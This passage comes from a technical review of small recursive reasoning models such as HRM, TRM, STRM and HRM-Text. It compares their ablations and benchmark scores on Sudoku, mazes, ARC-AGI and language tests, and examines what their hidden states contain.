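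A mistake that lasts for one call fills the fastest channel but hardly changes the slow ones. The network reads all the channels at every call, but the output layer reads only the slower half, so the fast channels work as a scratchpad that can affect the answer only through the slow ones. During training, the researchers also vary the rates at random so that the network can't depend on exact timing.

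STRM and TRM have the same number of parameters and make the same number of calls. On Sudoku-Extreme, STRM's best checkpoints averaged 92.1% over two runs, compared with 88.3% for TRM. Its final weights averaged 91.2%, compared with 77.3% for TRM. On six kinds of pencil puzzle, STRM scored 84.7% and TRM 76.3%, though TRM had only one run there. On ARC-AGI-1, STRM scored 50.0%, compared with TRM's published 44.6%.

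On Maze-Hard, the models scored about the same, with 94.2% for STRM and 94.5% for TRM. TRM's published score was 85.3%, and the new score is higher because Glass and colleagues corrected the training data. TRM's code had rotated and flipped the mazes together with their marked paths. A maze can have several shortest paths, and the transformed path was often not the one that the test set's rule counts as correct. Correcting the labels added about nine points, almost as much as the published gain from HRM to TRM.

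The ablations on Sudoku-Extreme separate the effect of slow updates from the effect of having a range of update speeds. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the test puzzles with the final weights.

| Version of STRM | Training puzzles | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95.6 | 91.2 |
| No random variation of the rates | 95.6 | 90.7 |
| Output layer reads every channel | 97.1 | 86.9 |
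| One rate of 1/7 for every channel | 96.1 | 81.9 |
| No averaging | 99.3 | 55.0 |

Without averaging, the model solved nearly all the training puzzles but only 55.0% of the test puzzles, a clear sign of memorisation. Using a single slow rate recovered 27 of the 36 lost points. Although that version has only one state and one speed, it beat TRM's final weights, but not its best checkpoints.

Using a range of rates added the other nine points. Part of this gain may come from reading the answer from only the slower half of the channels, which isn't possible when every channel has the same rate. A version with a range of rates and an output layer that read every channel averaged 86.9% accuracy, about halfway between the other two scores. But its two runs scored 83.4% and 90.5%, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the range of rates and how much from the readout.

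On Sudoku, slow updates matter most and a mixture of speeds probably helps, while a second module and a second state seem unnecessary. These results don't show that the slow part contains a plan. In both TRM and STRM, the output layer reads the answer from the slow part, so slow updates could help just by keeping the answer from changing too quickly.

### Do the states need to settle?

TRM backpropagates through more steps than HRM, so it doesn't rely on HRM's assumption that the states reach a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried replacing the recursion with a method that solves for a fixed point directly, but training slowed down and the model did worse on new puzzles. The paper concludes that reaching a fixed point isn't essential.

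Later experiments also suggest that the one-step gradient is too short. A two-layer URM without the convolution scored 22.5% on ARC-AGI-1 when errors were traced back through only the last of its eight loops, 39.5% with the last five and 36.25% with all eight. Shakhvalieva and colleagues found a similar pattern on an arithmetic task, in which the model is given the numbers and the result of a calculation and must fill in the operators. With the shortest gradient, it got 97% right when the results were in the range it had trained on, but only 14% when they were larger. A longer gradient raised accuracy on the larger results to 71%. The best length is uncertain, because the researchers ran each setting only once and the scores varied erratically. For example, accuracy on the larger results was 9% when errors were traced back through three high-level cycles and 66% with four.

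Es'kin and Smorkalov argue that settling is useful for another reason. A model may find the answer several segments before it stops, and the later segments then have to leave that answer alone. The correct answer should therefore be a stable equilibrium, a fixed point to which the state returns after a small disturbance. Their Contraction Mapping Model penalises any change that another update would make to the high-level state at the end of a segment:

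penalty = ( z_H − f_H(z_H + z_L) )²

A second penalty encourages stability. When a number in the state changes slightly, the next update multiplies that change by some factor, and the penalty pushes the average factor down to 1 or less. Es'kin and Smorkalov acknowledge that this condition is necessary but not sufficient for stability. For example, suppose the state has two numbers that don't affect each other, with factors of 0.2 and 1.5. The average, 0.85, meets the condition, but an error in the second number still grows by half at every update.

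The model's reported scores on Sudoku-Extreme are 93.7% with 5 million parameters and 85.4% with 0.26 million. The model also adds noise to its states and pushes the states of different puzzles apart, so these scores don't show how much the equilibrium contributes.

Glass and colleagues trained two other fixed-point models, FPRM and SFPRM, on the usual 1,000 Sudokus. Their best checkpoints averaged 71.1% and 73.6%, well below TRM's 88.3%, and SFPRM's final weights scored only 14.7%. The published scores for both are above 94%, but SFPRM's came from training on 5,000 puzzles, and FPRM's took up to 35,000 network calls per test puzzle, about 100 times as many as this comparison allowed. The developers' settings may also be wrong for the smaller budget. Fixed points can work well, but they don't seem to make it easier to learn from little data.

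A recursive model has to keep its states from growing without limit, even if they never settle. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid*, keep TRM's two states and its cycles but replace most of the attention with Mamba-2 layers. They argue that the recursion stays stable because the network normalises its state to a standard size after each addition. Many language models normalise only the input to each layer, so over hundreds of repetitions the state could grow until the calculation fails. Even with normalisation, accuracy on mazes in their experiments moved between 6% and 85% from one training checkpoint to another.

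Shakhvalieva and colleagues limit the size of each low-level update and use a learned gate to control how much of it is applied. This resembles STRM's averaging, except that the network sets the rate. Together with three other training measures, the gate reduced the standard deviation between runs on the Game of Life from 3.3 points to 0.1. Average accuracy improved more modestly, from 62.0% to 66.1%.

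### What parallel noisy runs add

A state can also stay close to a wrong answer. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) tracked TRM's answer state while the model worked on pencil puzzles. In failed runs, the state kept moving within one region where every answer it produced was wrong. Some successful runs spent several segments in such a region before suddenly leaving it.

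TRM always follows the same path on a given puzzle, so running it again doesn't help. Sghaier and colleagues run up to 100 copies in parallel and add random noise to the hidden state at every segment, without retraining the model. They take the answer from the copy whose halting output gives the highest confidence. On one puzzle that TRM had failed to solve, 8 of the 100 copies found the solution and the rest stayed stuck.

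The table compares a single run with 100 noisy ones. The last column gives the percentage of puzzles solved in at least one run, which is the score a perfect selection method would achieve.

| Puzzles | One run | Most confident copy | At least one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 87.3 | 98.75 | 99.1 |
| Maze-Hard | 83.8 | 84.5 | 95.7 |

On Sudoku, the halting output nearly always picked a correct answer if there was one. On mazes, it missed enough correct answers that the result barely beat a single run, and taking the most common answer worked a little better, at 87.0%. Part of the problem is that the test accepts only one of the possible shortest paths. On ARC-AGI-2, the two-attempt score stayed at 9.7% with 25 noisy copies.

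On the pencil puzzles, running one copy for longer helped much less than running many noisy copies. Increasing the segments from 16 to 1,600 raised accuracy on the validation puzzles from 81.2% to 83.4%, while 100 noisy copies with 16 segments each reached 94.6% with the same computation. Noise mattered most at the start. With 25 copies, accuracy was 89.6% with noise only at the start, 85.6% with noise only in the second half, and 91.8% with noise at every segment.

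STRM's Sudoku accuracy also rose with extra segments, from 91.2% with 16 to 96.7% with 64, using a single run and no noise. The 98.75% from TRM's noisy copies took 100 runs of 64 segments, or 400 times the computation of an ordinary TRM run. These gains are larger than the four-point gap between the best checkpoints of STRM and TRM, so a comparison between one level and two can easily mislead unless the models get the same amount of computation at test time.

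## Do these recursive designs work for language and for agents?

HRM and its successors start with a complete grid, revise every cell in parallel and learn from one correct solution. Language doesn't fit this scheme easily. A Sudoku cell holds one of nine digits, while a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The model writes from left to right, so it can't change an early word the way HRM can change an early guess. Most requests have many acceptable answers, so there is no single correct answer to compare a draft with. General questions also require facts, and repeating a calculation won't supply one that the model never learned.

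### How HRM-Text works

*HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the two-speed design to language. Sapient released the billion-parameter model in May 2026. The fast and slow modules each have 16 Transformer layers instead of four. To predict a token, the model runs the fast module three times and the slow module once, then repeats this cycle once. These eight runs take the text through 8 × 16 = 128 layers, although the model stores only 32. An output layer then predicts the next token from the high-level state, z_H.

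HRM adds the puzzle to the fast module's input at every call. HRM-Text uses the token embeddings only as the starting value of z_H, according to the code on the model's documentation page, Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B*. The two states therefore have to carry the text as well as any plan for the answer. HRM-Text also has no learned halting rule and no outer loop around its eight calls, although ARC Prize found that the outer loop mattered most on ARC-AGI.

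As Wang and Reid noted about TRM, a recursive model's state can grow out of control if the network normalises only the input to each layer. Normalising the state after every addition keeps its size fixed but weakens the training signal as it passes back through the layers.

HRM-Text combines the two in a method called MagicNorm. The layers inside a module normalise only their inputs, and a final step normalises the whole state as it leaves the module:

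new state = Norm( old state + sum of the layers' updates )

The state can grow within a module, but it returns to a standard size after each of the eight calls. Training traces errors back through only the last few calls, so the training signal passes through fewer than eight of these resizing steps.

As training progresses, it traces errors back through more of the module calls. The calls run in the order L L L H L L L H, where L is the fast module and H is the slow one. At first, training traces errors through only the last L and the last H, as in the original HRM. Later, it traces them through the last five calls, from the first H onwards. Training can then adjust the first slow update according to how well it helps the fast updates that follow, which isn't possible when it covers only the last two calls.

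Most language models first learn to predict raw text. HRM-Text learns only from pairs of instructions and responses, and the loss covers only the response. Because the model never has to predict the instruction, each instruction token can attend to all the others in the instruction, including later ones. This arrangement, called PrefixLM, lets the network process the whole question at once, as the puzzle models do, though it still writes the answer from left to right.

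A tag before each instruction sets the style of the answer, such as a direct answer or a chain of thought. Wang and colleagues removed the long reasoning traces that some datasets mark as "thinking", so that the model would rely more on its internal computation. But other worked solutions stayed in the data, and Sapient Intelligence recommends the chain-of-thought tag for maths. The maths scores therefore probably reflect written steps as well as hidden computation.

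### What the scores compare

HRM-Text trained on 40 billion unique tokens, repeating some for a total of 60 billion. The run took 46 hours on 16 H100 processors, which would cost $1,472 at $2 per processor-hour. The table compares its accuracy (%) with that of other open models. DROP is a benchmark of questions about a passage. Ouro is a looped language model that repeats all its layers at a single speed.

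| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | DROP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text | 1 billion | 0.06 trillion | 60.7 | 82.2 | 84.5 | 56.2 |
| Ouro | 1.4 billion | 7 trillion | 67.4 | 49.7 | 78.9 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 billion | 36 trillion | 64.5 | 30.8 | 53.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 9 trillion | 58.0 | 45.2 | 77.7 | 48.0 |
| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 65.8 | 71.5 | 75.5 | 40.0 |

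HRM-Text did best on DROP and on both maths tests, but three of the other four models beat it on MMLU, which depends more on factual knowledge. These results are striking for such a small budget, but they don't show how much the architecture contributed, because the models trained on different data. HRM-Text trained only on instructions followed by responses, which is also the format of most tests.

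The pairs come from public collections that held 176.5 billion tokens before sampling. General instruction sets such as FLAN, which recasts existing language datasets as instructions and answers, made up 138.7 billion of these. Another 21.7 billion came from SYNTH, a set of rewritten Wikipedia knowledge. The rest included maths solutions, textbook exercises, questions from the web and the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. Limits on the larger collections changed these proportions in the final mixture.

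Other language models evidently produced part of this material. Wang and colleagues tag SYNTH and most of the maths and textbook answers as synthetic in style, and they attribute most of the removed reasoning traces to models trained with reinforcement learning. Some of HRM-Text's ability may therefore come from larger models whose training cost isn't included in the $1,472. The claim that HRM-Text used 96 to 432 times less computation than its competitors also covers only its own training.

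Wang and colleagues also checked whether test questions appeared in the training data by looking for matching strings of 13 or 20 tokens. With 13-token strings, 31% of the DROP questions overlapped almost completely with the training data. HRM-Text scored 85.5% on those and 81.1% on the questions with no overlap, so direct copying explains little of its DROP score. But this check can miss paraphrased questions, and it doesn't measure how much the model gained from training on similar ones.

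### How much does the architecture add?

The most complete comparison in the HRM-Text paper is between a billion-parameter Transformer and HRM, trained on the same pairs with the same amount of computation. The table gives average accuracy (%) over eight tests.

| What training does | Transformer | HRM |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the instruction and the response | 41.9 | 51.5 |
| Predicts only the response | 57.6 | 62.3 |
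| Also lets instruction tokens attend in both directions | 65.3 | 73.4 |

The two training changes raised the Transformer's average by 23 points, and switching to HRM added another 8. So the training changes account for about three quarters of the total gain. Every model in the table learned from instruction pairs, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the pairs help compared with raw text.

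An eight-point gain is still substantial, but the two models use different amounts of computation per token. HRM uses four times as much as a single pass through its layers. To use the same compute budget, the Transformer trained on 170 billion tokens instead of 60 billion, so it repeated more of the data. A deep Transformer with 3 billion parameters, which is closer to HRM in computation per token, scored 77.0% on DROP, compared with HRM's 82.2%.

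On the same test, a flat looped Transformer with a billion parameters scored 76.2%, and RINS, another recursive design, scored 79.9%. HRM scored higher than both, which suggests that something in its design helps. But it differs from a flat loop in having separate weights and a second state as well as two speeds, so the gain may not come from the two speeds.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version with shared weights, modelled on TRM. With 0.6 billion parameters, it beat HRM by 79.9% to 78.1% on DROP and roughly tied with it on GSM8K and MATH. But it used twice the computation, because its single module is as large as HRM's two modules together. At a billion parameters, they matched HRM's computation by cutting the fast updates from three per cycle to one. Training became unstable, and the model scored 67.6% on GSM8K, compared with HRM's 84.5%. The cut in updates may have caused this,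 so the result doesn't show that sharing weights fails at that size.

Wang and colleagues suggest that HRM works because more of its layers are useful. They applied the output layer to hidden states partway through the network, a method called the logit lens. The predictions of the Transformer and the flat loop settled in fairly early layers, while HRM's kept changing in the deeper ones. This is evidence that the late calls affect the answer, but it doesn't show whether the slow module directs the fast one.

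### An independent group reuses the code

In *LoopVL*, Qian, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with HRM-Text's public code and training data, plus 15 billion tokens of their own. They then connected it to an image encoder and trained it to answer questions about pictures. The result suggests that other researchers can successfully train models with this design, but the team evaluated theirs on tests with images, so the result doesn't confirm HRM-Text's scores on MMLU or MATH.

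In a matched-data comparison, LoopVL beat a Transformer with the same number of layers on all eight tests. It also beat two Transformers with about 4 billion parameters on five of the eight, while using slightly less training computation. All three baselines were ordinary Transformers, so the comparison supports repeated computation in general.

In another experiment, more directly relevant to the two speeds, Qian and colleagues trained four versions from scratch, each with a different order of calls. The table gives accuracy (%) on three of the five tests they used. MMStar and RealWorldQA test image understanding, and ChartQA consists of questions about charts.

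| Order of calls | Layers in sequence | MMStar | RealWorldQA | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L H | 32 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 51.1 |
| L L L H | 64 | 58.1 | 59.6 | 60.4 |
| L H L H | 64 | 60.8 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| L L L H L L L H | 128 | 63.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 |

The two 64-layer versions do the same amount of computation, and the one that alternates L and H, running both modules at the same rate, did better on all five tests. The order L L L H is also handicapped, though, because its only slow update comes at the end and can't influence any fast update. The full two-speed schedule did best, but it is also twice as deep. A fair test of the two-speed design would train a model that alternates L and H four times, which would also have 128 layers.

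Extra cycles at test time made the finished LoopVL model worse. A third cycle lowered its MMStar score from 63.5% to 58.2%, and a fourth lowered it to 24.0%. But extra segments often improved the puzzle models' accuracy on Sudoku. One likely reason for the difference is that the puzzle models were trained to give a full answer after every segment, while LoopVL was trained with exactly two cycles and answered only after the second.

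### Did Han's flat loop fail to train?

*Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (Han, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for two speeds. The two-speed model has one Transformer layer in each module and runs the fast module 12 times, with the slow one running after every third fast step. The flat model repeats a single layer 12 times. Both models have about 1.2 billion parameters and were trained for 10,000 steps on web text.

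The two-speed model reached a loss of 4.18 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), and the flat one reached 7.58. Lower loss means better prediction. These losses are equivalent to choosing among about 65 and about 2,000 equally likely tokens, respectively. Random guessing over the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would give 10.8 nats. Wider networks and different learning rates led to similar results, so Han concludes that flat repetition has a structural limit of around 7.6 nats.

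The paper's other experiments make a training failure a more likely explanation. An ordinary 12-layer Transformer stalled at 7.585 in an early run, which Han classed as a failure. With corrected settings, the same design reached 5.40 after 10,000 steps and 4.25 after 60,000. The other network's result was almost the same as the failed run's, so a fundamental limit seems an unlikely explanation for it.

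A flat model with 474 million parameters also reached a lower loss (6.40) than the versions with 820 million and 1.2 billion, which stalled at about 7.6. Another flat model, which repeated its layer 48 times, reached 5.74 after 3,000 steps before its loss began to swing up and down. If flat repetition itself caused the stall, these two models should have stalled near 7.6 too.

Several of the flat models began training with a loss far worse than random guessing. The 1.2-billion-parameter model started at 139, and two of the 820-million-parameter runs started above 90. Han attributes this to numerical problems and notes that the loss recovered within 500 steps. A third run started normally, at 12.0, and still stalled at 7.62, so bad starts can't fully explain the stalling. The flat models may have got stuck in a simple solution, such as predicting common tokens whatever the context, but Han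 doesn't test this.

Other groups have trained flat loops without hitting this limit. Ouro and the flat loop in the HRM-Text paper both answer questions well, which a model with a loss of 7.6 could hardly do. Han's comparison is therefore weak evidence about flat loops that train properly.

Han's results don't clearly favour two speeds even within the hierarchical model. When the slow module ran after every fast step, with four steps in total, the loss was 4.08, compared with 4.20 for the standard 12-step schedule in the same set of experiments. The shorter schedule had an advantage in training, because the gradient covered two of its four steps instead of two of 12. But the result contradicts the idea that the slow module has to run less often than the fast one.

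Han also froze the slow state at its starting value when testing the trained model, and the loss rose from 4.31 to 8.31. The output depends on the slow state, but this test exaggerates how much. The starting state is a vector of length 57, and normal updates shrink it to between 7 and 10. Freezing it therefore gives the later fast steps an input several times larger than any they received in training.

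The comparison with an ordinary four-layer Transformer of similar size is more informative. After a search over eight combinations of settings for each model, the two-speed model reached 4.31 and the Transformer 4.54. In a separate experiment that used the same fixed settings across three random seeds, the Transformer did better, with 4.70 against the two-speed model's 4.90. The two-speed model also generated text about five times more slowly, at 61 tokens per second compared with the Transformer's 319.

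A version of HRM's outer loop made the language model worse. Running two passes, with a loss computed after each, raised the final loss from 4.22 to 4.29, and three passes raised it to 4.87. Han blames this on adding up the gradients from each pass, but the paper's formula averages them, so the cause is unclear.

### Adding a second state and nothing else

In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) change one feature of a looped language model at a time. Each model has 730 million parameters and was trained on 336 billion tokens. The basic version runs all 28 of its layers four times, for a total of 112 layers in sequence.

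In the next version, the first eight and last eight layers run once, and only the 12 in the middle repeat, eight times. This also gives 8 + 12 × 8 + 8 = 112 layer runs. A third version adds the output of the first eight layers to the state before every repetition, so that the loop keeps access to the text. The last version splits the state into a high-level and a low-level state. It still calls the same 12 layers eight times, but six of the calls update the low-level state and two update the high-level state, in the same order as in HRM-Text.

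The table gives accuracy (%) on four of the ten tests, with ordinary Transformers for comparison. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | MMLU | DROP | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 28 layers | 39.9 | 31.0 | 12.8 | 29.1 |
| Loop over all layers | 46.3 | 36.4 | 20.8 | 55.0 |
| Loop over the middle layers | 47.3 | 39.0 | 32.8 | 62.0 |
| Repeated access to the text | 49.8 | 40.4 | 29.2 | 59.5 |
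| Second state | 49.5 | 42.2 | 22.0 | 57.3 |
| Ordinary, 112 layers | 54.9 | 40.9 | 47.6 | 64.2 |

Flat repetition works here, since it raised GSM8K accuracy from 29.1% to 55.0% without adding parameters. A 112-layer Transformer that does about as much computation scored even higher on most tests, but it has about four times as many parameters.

Adding the second state brought no consistent benefit. Scores rose by more than one point on three of the ten tests and fell by more than one point on three others, compared with the version just before it. The average fell by 0.6 points, mainly because of a 7.2-point drop on MATH500. Part of that drop may come from starting the low-level state with random noise. A one-state model lost 1.8 points on MATH500 when its state started from noise, although it gained slightly on GSM8K.

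These results agree with Rodrigues and Kang's finding that a recurrent Transformer solved slightly more Sudoku puzzles than HRM. But Huang and colleagues didn't repeat their experiments with different random seeds, so small differences may be due to chance. They also used the same 12 layers for both states, whereas HRM-Text has a separate module for each. Separate modules might therefore explain HRM's advantage in Sapient's own tests, and Huang and colleagues were still evaluating a version with them when they published in July 2026.

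HRM-Text repeats its calculation at each position in the text, but different speeds could also help a model track the text over different timescales, much as the clockwork network's modules do. *Harmonic* (2026) describes a small language model with three levels that work this way. Giving all the levels the same range of timescales raised the loss from 8.18 to 8.68 bits per token. However, an ordinary network of the same type and size had a loss of 8.29, so the version with equal timescales may simply have been a poor design.

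### Agents in changing mazes

An agent has to act while its surroundings change, often without seeing all of them. A Sudoku solver can keep revising one grid, but an agent may find that a route it just planned is now blocked. It may also have no labelled correct action to learn from at each step.

In *HRM-Agent*, Dang and Rawlinson (2025) adapted HRM to these conditions. They trained it only with reinforcement learning, so it learned from rewards instead of completed solutions. The agent learned to reach goals in uncertain mazes that changed over time.

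The original HRM starts each new puzzle from the same fixed states and can't reuse its work when a problem changes. Dang and Rawlinson report evidence that their agent does reuse computation from earlier moments in the maze. Such reuse is closer to planning than a high Sudoku score is, because a useful plan has to last for several actions. But the reused information could be a map of the maze or a half-finished calculation rather than a plan. To tell which, researchers would have to intervene causally on the carried-over state, as Kobayashi and colleagues tried with their simulated ant.

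Han suggests that a two-speed language model might suit robots, whose joints need commands 50 to 200 times per second while a planner may update only one to ten times per second. The paper doesn't test this, and the analogy is loose because Han's model runs both modules several times before each token. The slow module therefore finishes its updates before every output, whereas a robot's planner would have to keep its state across many outputs. The model's slow generation would also be a problem for real-time control.

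HRM-Text isn't ready for agent work either. It can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, and Sapient Intelligence says the model wasn't trained for multi-turn conversations. It is also weak at programming, because its training data included no code datasets. In early experiments, outside developers reportedly raised its coding scores from low single digits to between 40 and 50 by training it further on about a billion tokens of code. Sapient's chief executive, Guan Wang, said the model is "not yet a plug-and-play ChatGPT replacement" (The Indian Express, 2026).

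There is much less evidence on agents than on language. HRM-Agent moves through mazes, HRM-Text answers written questions and LoopVL answers questions about images. None of these experiments tests whether a two-speed model can use a browser, edit files or recover from a failed command during a long task.

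## What do the two levels of a puzzle model contain?

HRM has to produce a complete grid from its high-level state, z_H, after every segment. Wang and colleagues' description of the high-level module suggests that z_H may also contain a plan, such as which part of the puzzle to solve next. In 2026, four research groups examined the hidden states of HRM and related models.

### Removing, freezing and swapping the states

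Rodrigues and Kang altered one state at a time while released HRM models worked through all 16 segments. In separate experiments, they set every number in the state to zero, froze the state from a chosen segment onwards, and replaced it with the state from a different puzzle at the same segment.

The table shows the change in percentage points. For Sudoku, the measure is the share of correct cells, normally about 80%. For mazes, it is the share of answers with a valid path from start to goal, normally about 93%.

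| Change | Sudoku, z_H | Sudoku, z_L | Mazes, z_H | Mazes, z_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroed at every segment | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Zeroed at the last segment only | −26.0 | less than 1 lost | −38.5 | at most 4.5 lost |
| Frozen from the fifth segment | −2.0 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Swapped at the fifth segment | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| Swapped at the last segment | −66.7 | −0.1 | −26 | 43 to 56 lost |

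The swaps give the clearest result for Sudoku. Replacing z_H with another puzzle's z_H in the last segment cut accuracy from 78.3% to 11.6%, about what random digits would score. The output moved towards the other puzzle's constraints, and the model overwrote some of the digits given in its own puzzle. A swap at the fifth segment lowered accuracy nearly as much, although the low-level module kept receiving the correct clues for another 11 segments. So z_H holds the evolving grid, and the model rarely recovers once that grid is replaced with another puzzle's.

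Zeroing either state at every segment left about 62% of the cells correct, which is roughly what a one-pass Transformer scored in the same paper. HRM apparently needs both states to benefit from repetition. Zeroing z_H at a single segment reduced accuracy more the later it happened, by 6.8 points at the first segment and 26.0 at the last. This pattern fits a solution that builds up in z_H, but it could also arise because late zeroing leaves the model fewer segments to rebuild the state.

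Freezing doesn't have that problem. Freezing z_H near the start lowered the score by 9.1 points, while freezing it from the fifth segment lowered it by only 2.0, so most of the useful changes come early.

Rodrigues and Kang also moved z_H between segments of the same Sudoku. Putting a late state into the third segment raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, and putting an earlier state into one of the last three segments lowered it by 0.2 to 0.6 points. They see this as evidence of steady refinement. But moving a late state back also gives the model extra segments to work on it, which could explain the small gain.

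In mazes, swapping in z_H from another maze before the last segment did almost no harm, presumably because the low-level state, z_L, could restore the right information in time. Swapping in z_L from another maze spoiled about half of the paths. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that z_L carries the intermediate path and that z_H matters most for the final output. However, some of the damage from swapping z_L could come from the wrong walls rather than the wrong path, since a probe can read the walls from z_L perfectly.

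In mazes, a plan also has little time to unfold over many segments. The share of valid paths rose from 24.7% after the first segment to 88.7% after the second, then levelled off near 93%.

The same architecture therefore stores its working answer in different places for different puzzles. For Sudoku, the paper describes z_H as a "dynamic plan" in a caption but as a solution state in the main text. "Solution state" fits the experiments better, because swapping z_H replaces the whole grid along with any plan.

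### Where the two roles come from

HRM's modules have separate weights, so they could easily learn different jobs. *One Model, Two Roles* (Shen, Su and Kyrillidis, 2026) tested whether a single network can develop two roles. Its model uses the same weights for both updates, as TRM does, but keeps HRM's update schedule and one-step gradient. The puzzle enters only the low-level updates.

The researchers applied the output layer to both states after every update. The high-level state always produced a complete grid, even when the grid was wrong. The low-level state left some cells undecided, and the set of undecided cells changed from one update to the next. This happened in all five training runs for both Sudoku and mazes.

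This method can reveal a draft answer but not a plan, because the output layer can only turn a state into grid cells. Training also never requires the low-level state to produce a readable answer, so an undecided cell may not mean that the model is uncertain about it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the decoded grids don't establish what each state computes.

The split nearly vanished when both kinds of update received the puzzle. That version still ran at two speeds, so different speeds alone didn't produce the two roles. Average accuracy on Sudoku was about 51.5% when both updates received the same number of copies of the puzzle and about 59% when one received more. Accuracy was the same whether the low or the high level received more.

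Shen and colleagues think the network needs a signal that identifies the state it is updating. To test this, they gave both updates the puzzle and put a learned marker in front of the grid, a different one for each level. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 58.2%. Adding the same kind of signal to every cell's vector didn't help. A model with one state that received the puzzle only at some updates scored 51.1%, so the network also seems to need separate places to store the two kinds of result. The evidence for the marker is the rise in accuracy, not a return of the undecided cells.

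In another experiment, the researchers froze one state while the other kept updating. Accuracy fell to 0% whichever state they froze. They describe the states as dynamically interdependent. If the freeze lasted the whole run, though, the model's architecture is enough to explain this result, because the answer comes from z_H and information about the puzzle reaches z_H only through z_L.

### Steady correction or sudden leaps?

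Averages over many puzzles can hide how a model solves a single one. Ren and Liu found that HRM's average loss on Sudoku falls smoothly from segment to segment. But on a single puzzle, the loss typically drops quickly at first, stays level for many segments, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never reaches it.

Suppose that 16 puzzles each have 20 wrong cells until the model suddenly solves them, the first at segment 1, the second at segment 2, and so on. The average number of wrong cells falls by 1.25 per segment, although no puzzle improves gradually. Rodrigues and Kang infer steady refinement from averages over 1,000 puzzles, and those averages could hide similar leaps.

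During a plateau, the state often stays near a false fixed point, which produces a wrong grid that further updates barely change. Ren and Liu measured how wrong these grids are by counting repeated digits in every row, column and box. For example, a row with three 5s adds 2 to the count. In an example they mapped in detail, the false fixed point was in a shallow dip. Moving towards the correct solution first raised the count slightly and then reduced it to zero. A process that made only small improvements would get stuck in such a dip, but Ren and Liu caution that HRM may not be minimising this count.

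The dip may also help explain why a swapped-in state persists. Another puzzle's finished grid has no repeated digits, so its only conflicts are with the clues, and this count doesn't include those.

In Rodrigues and Kang's sample of 200 Sudokus, the high-level state almost stopped moving when the model succeeded but kept oscillating when it failed. Ren and Liu describe some failures in which the state settles and others in which it doesn't.

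HRM also makes mistakes that would be strange for a system following a plan. Ren and Liu gave it Sudokus with one row or one cell missing. It kept the right answer to the end only about 75% of the time, and it sometimes got nearly the whole grid wrong when a single cell was blank. They attribute these failures to the training data, which contained only very hard puzzles. Adding a partly solved copy of each training puzzle eliminated the failures and raised accuracy on hard Sudokus from 55.0% to 59.9%.

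The team improved accuracy further by letting the model try each puzzle several times. In some attempts, a program swapped digits throughout the grid. Other attempts used versions of the model saved at different points in training. The team then took a vote among the attempts that halted. The vote and the new training data together raised accuracy to 96.9%.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning, partly because deliberate reasoning should gain little from repeated attempts. This argument is too strong for hard Sudokus, on which even the solver tdoku has to guess. But a solver that backtracks keeps a record of its guesses so it can undo them, and none of the four groups reports finding such a record in the states of these models.

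The model wanders less on mazes. It usually finds the path in the first few segments, and most failures come from states that don't stay stable. Combining several attempts raised accuracy from 74.5% to 93.3%.

### Readable information that the model may not use

A conflict count would be useful to a model that corrects its own draft. Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes to predict from a cell's vector whether the cell's digit was repeated in the same row, column or box. After the last segment, the probes were right 87% to 88% of the time for both states.

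Some of the other probes did only about as well as always guessing the most common answer. One predicted from z_H whether a cell's digit was correct, with 82.5% accuracy, but about 82% of the cells were correct. Another predicted from z_L whether a maze path was valid, with 92.1% accuracy, when about 92% of the paths were valid. The figures for rule violations are hard to judge without knowing how common violations were.

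To test whether the model uses what the probes find, the researchers removed each probe's direction from the state. If w is the direction, with length 1, and z is the state, the calculation is:

new z = z − (z · w) × w

For example, if the state is (5, 0) and the probe direction is (0.6, 0.8), the probe reads 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) from the state leaves (3.2, −2.4), and the probe then reads 0. The part of the state perpendicular to the probe direction is unchanged.

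On Sudoku and mazes, removing the probe directions had little effect, about the same as removing random directions. So even when a probe can read information from a state, the model may not use that information through that direction. This experiment gives no support for the idea that HRM solves Sudoku by checking a list of violations, which the probe results alone might suggest.

The test doesn't rule out that the model uses the property either. Each cell's vector has 512 numbers, and the same information may be available in several directions, so removing one direction may leave enough for the model to work normally. A stricter test would keep removing directions until no new probe could read the property.

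### Do sparse autoencoders find the important parts?

A sparse autoencoder is meant to split a hidden state into meaningful parts without labels for those parts. An encoder turns the state into a longer list of numbers, called features, and a decoder rebuilds the state from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises active features, so only a few are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will match one recognisable property, such as "this digit is repeated in its box".

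Rodrigues and Kang turned HRM's 512 numbers per cell into 2,048 features, but none clearly matched a single Sudoku property. The feature with the strongest match correlated with repeats in a box (0.41) and almost as strongly with another property (0.40).

They then set some of the features to zero, rebuilt the state and let the model continue. The table compares zeroing the 50 most active features with zeroing 50 random ones. The figures are changes in percentage points, and the ARC-AGI-2 score is the share of cells with the right colour.

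| Puzzles | Most active 50 | Random 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Mazes | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | +1.27 | +1.28 |

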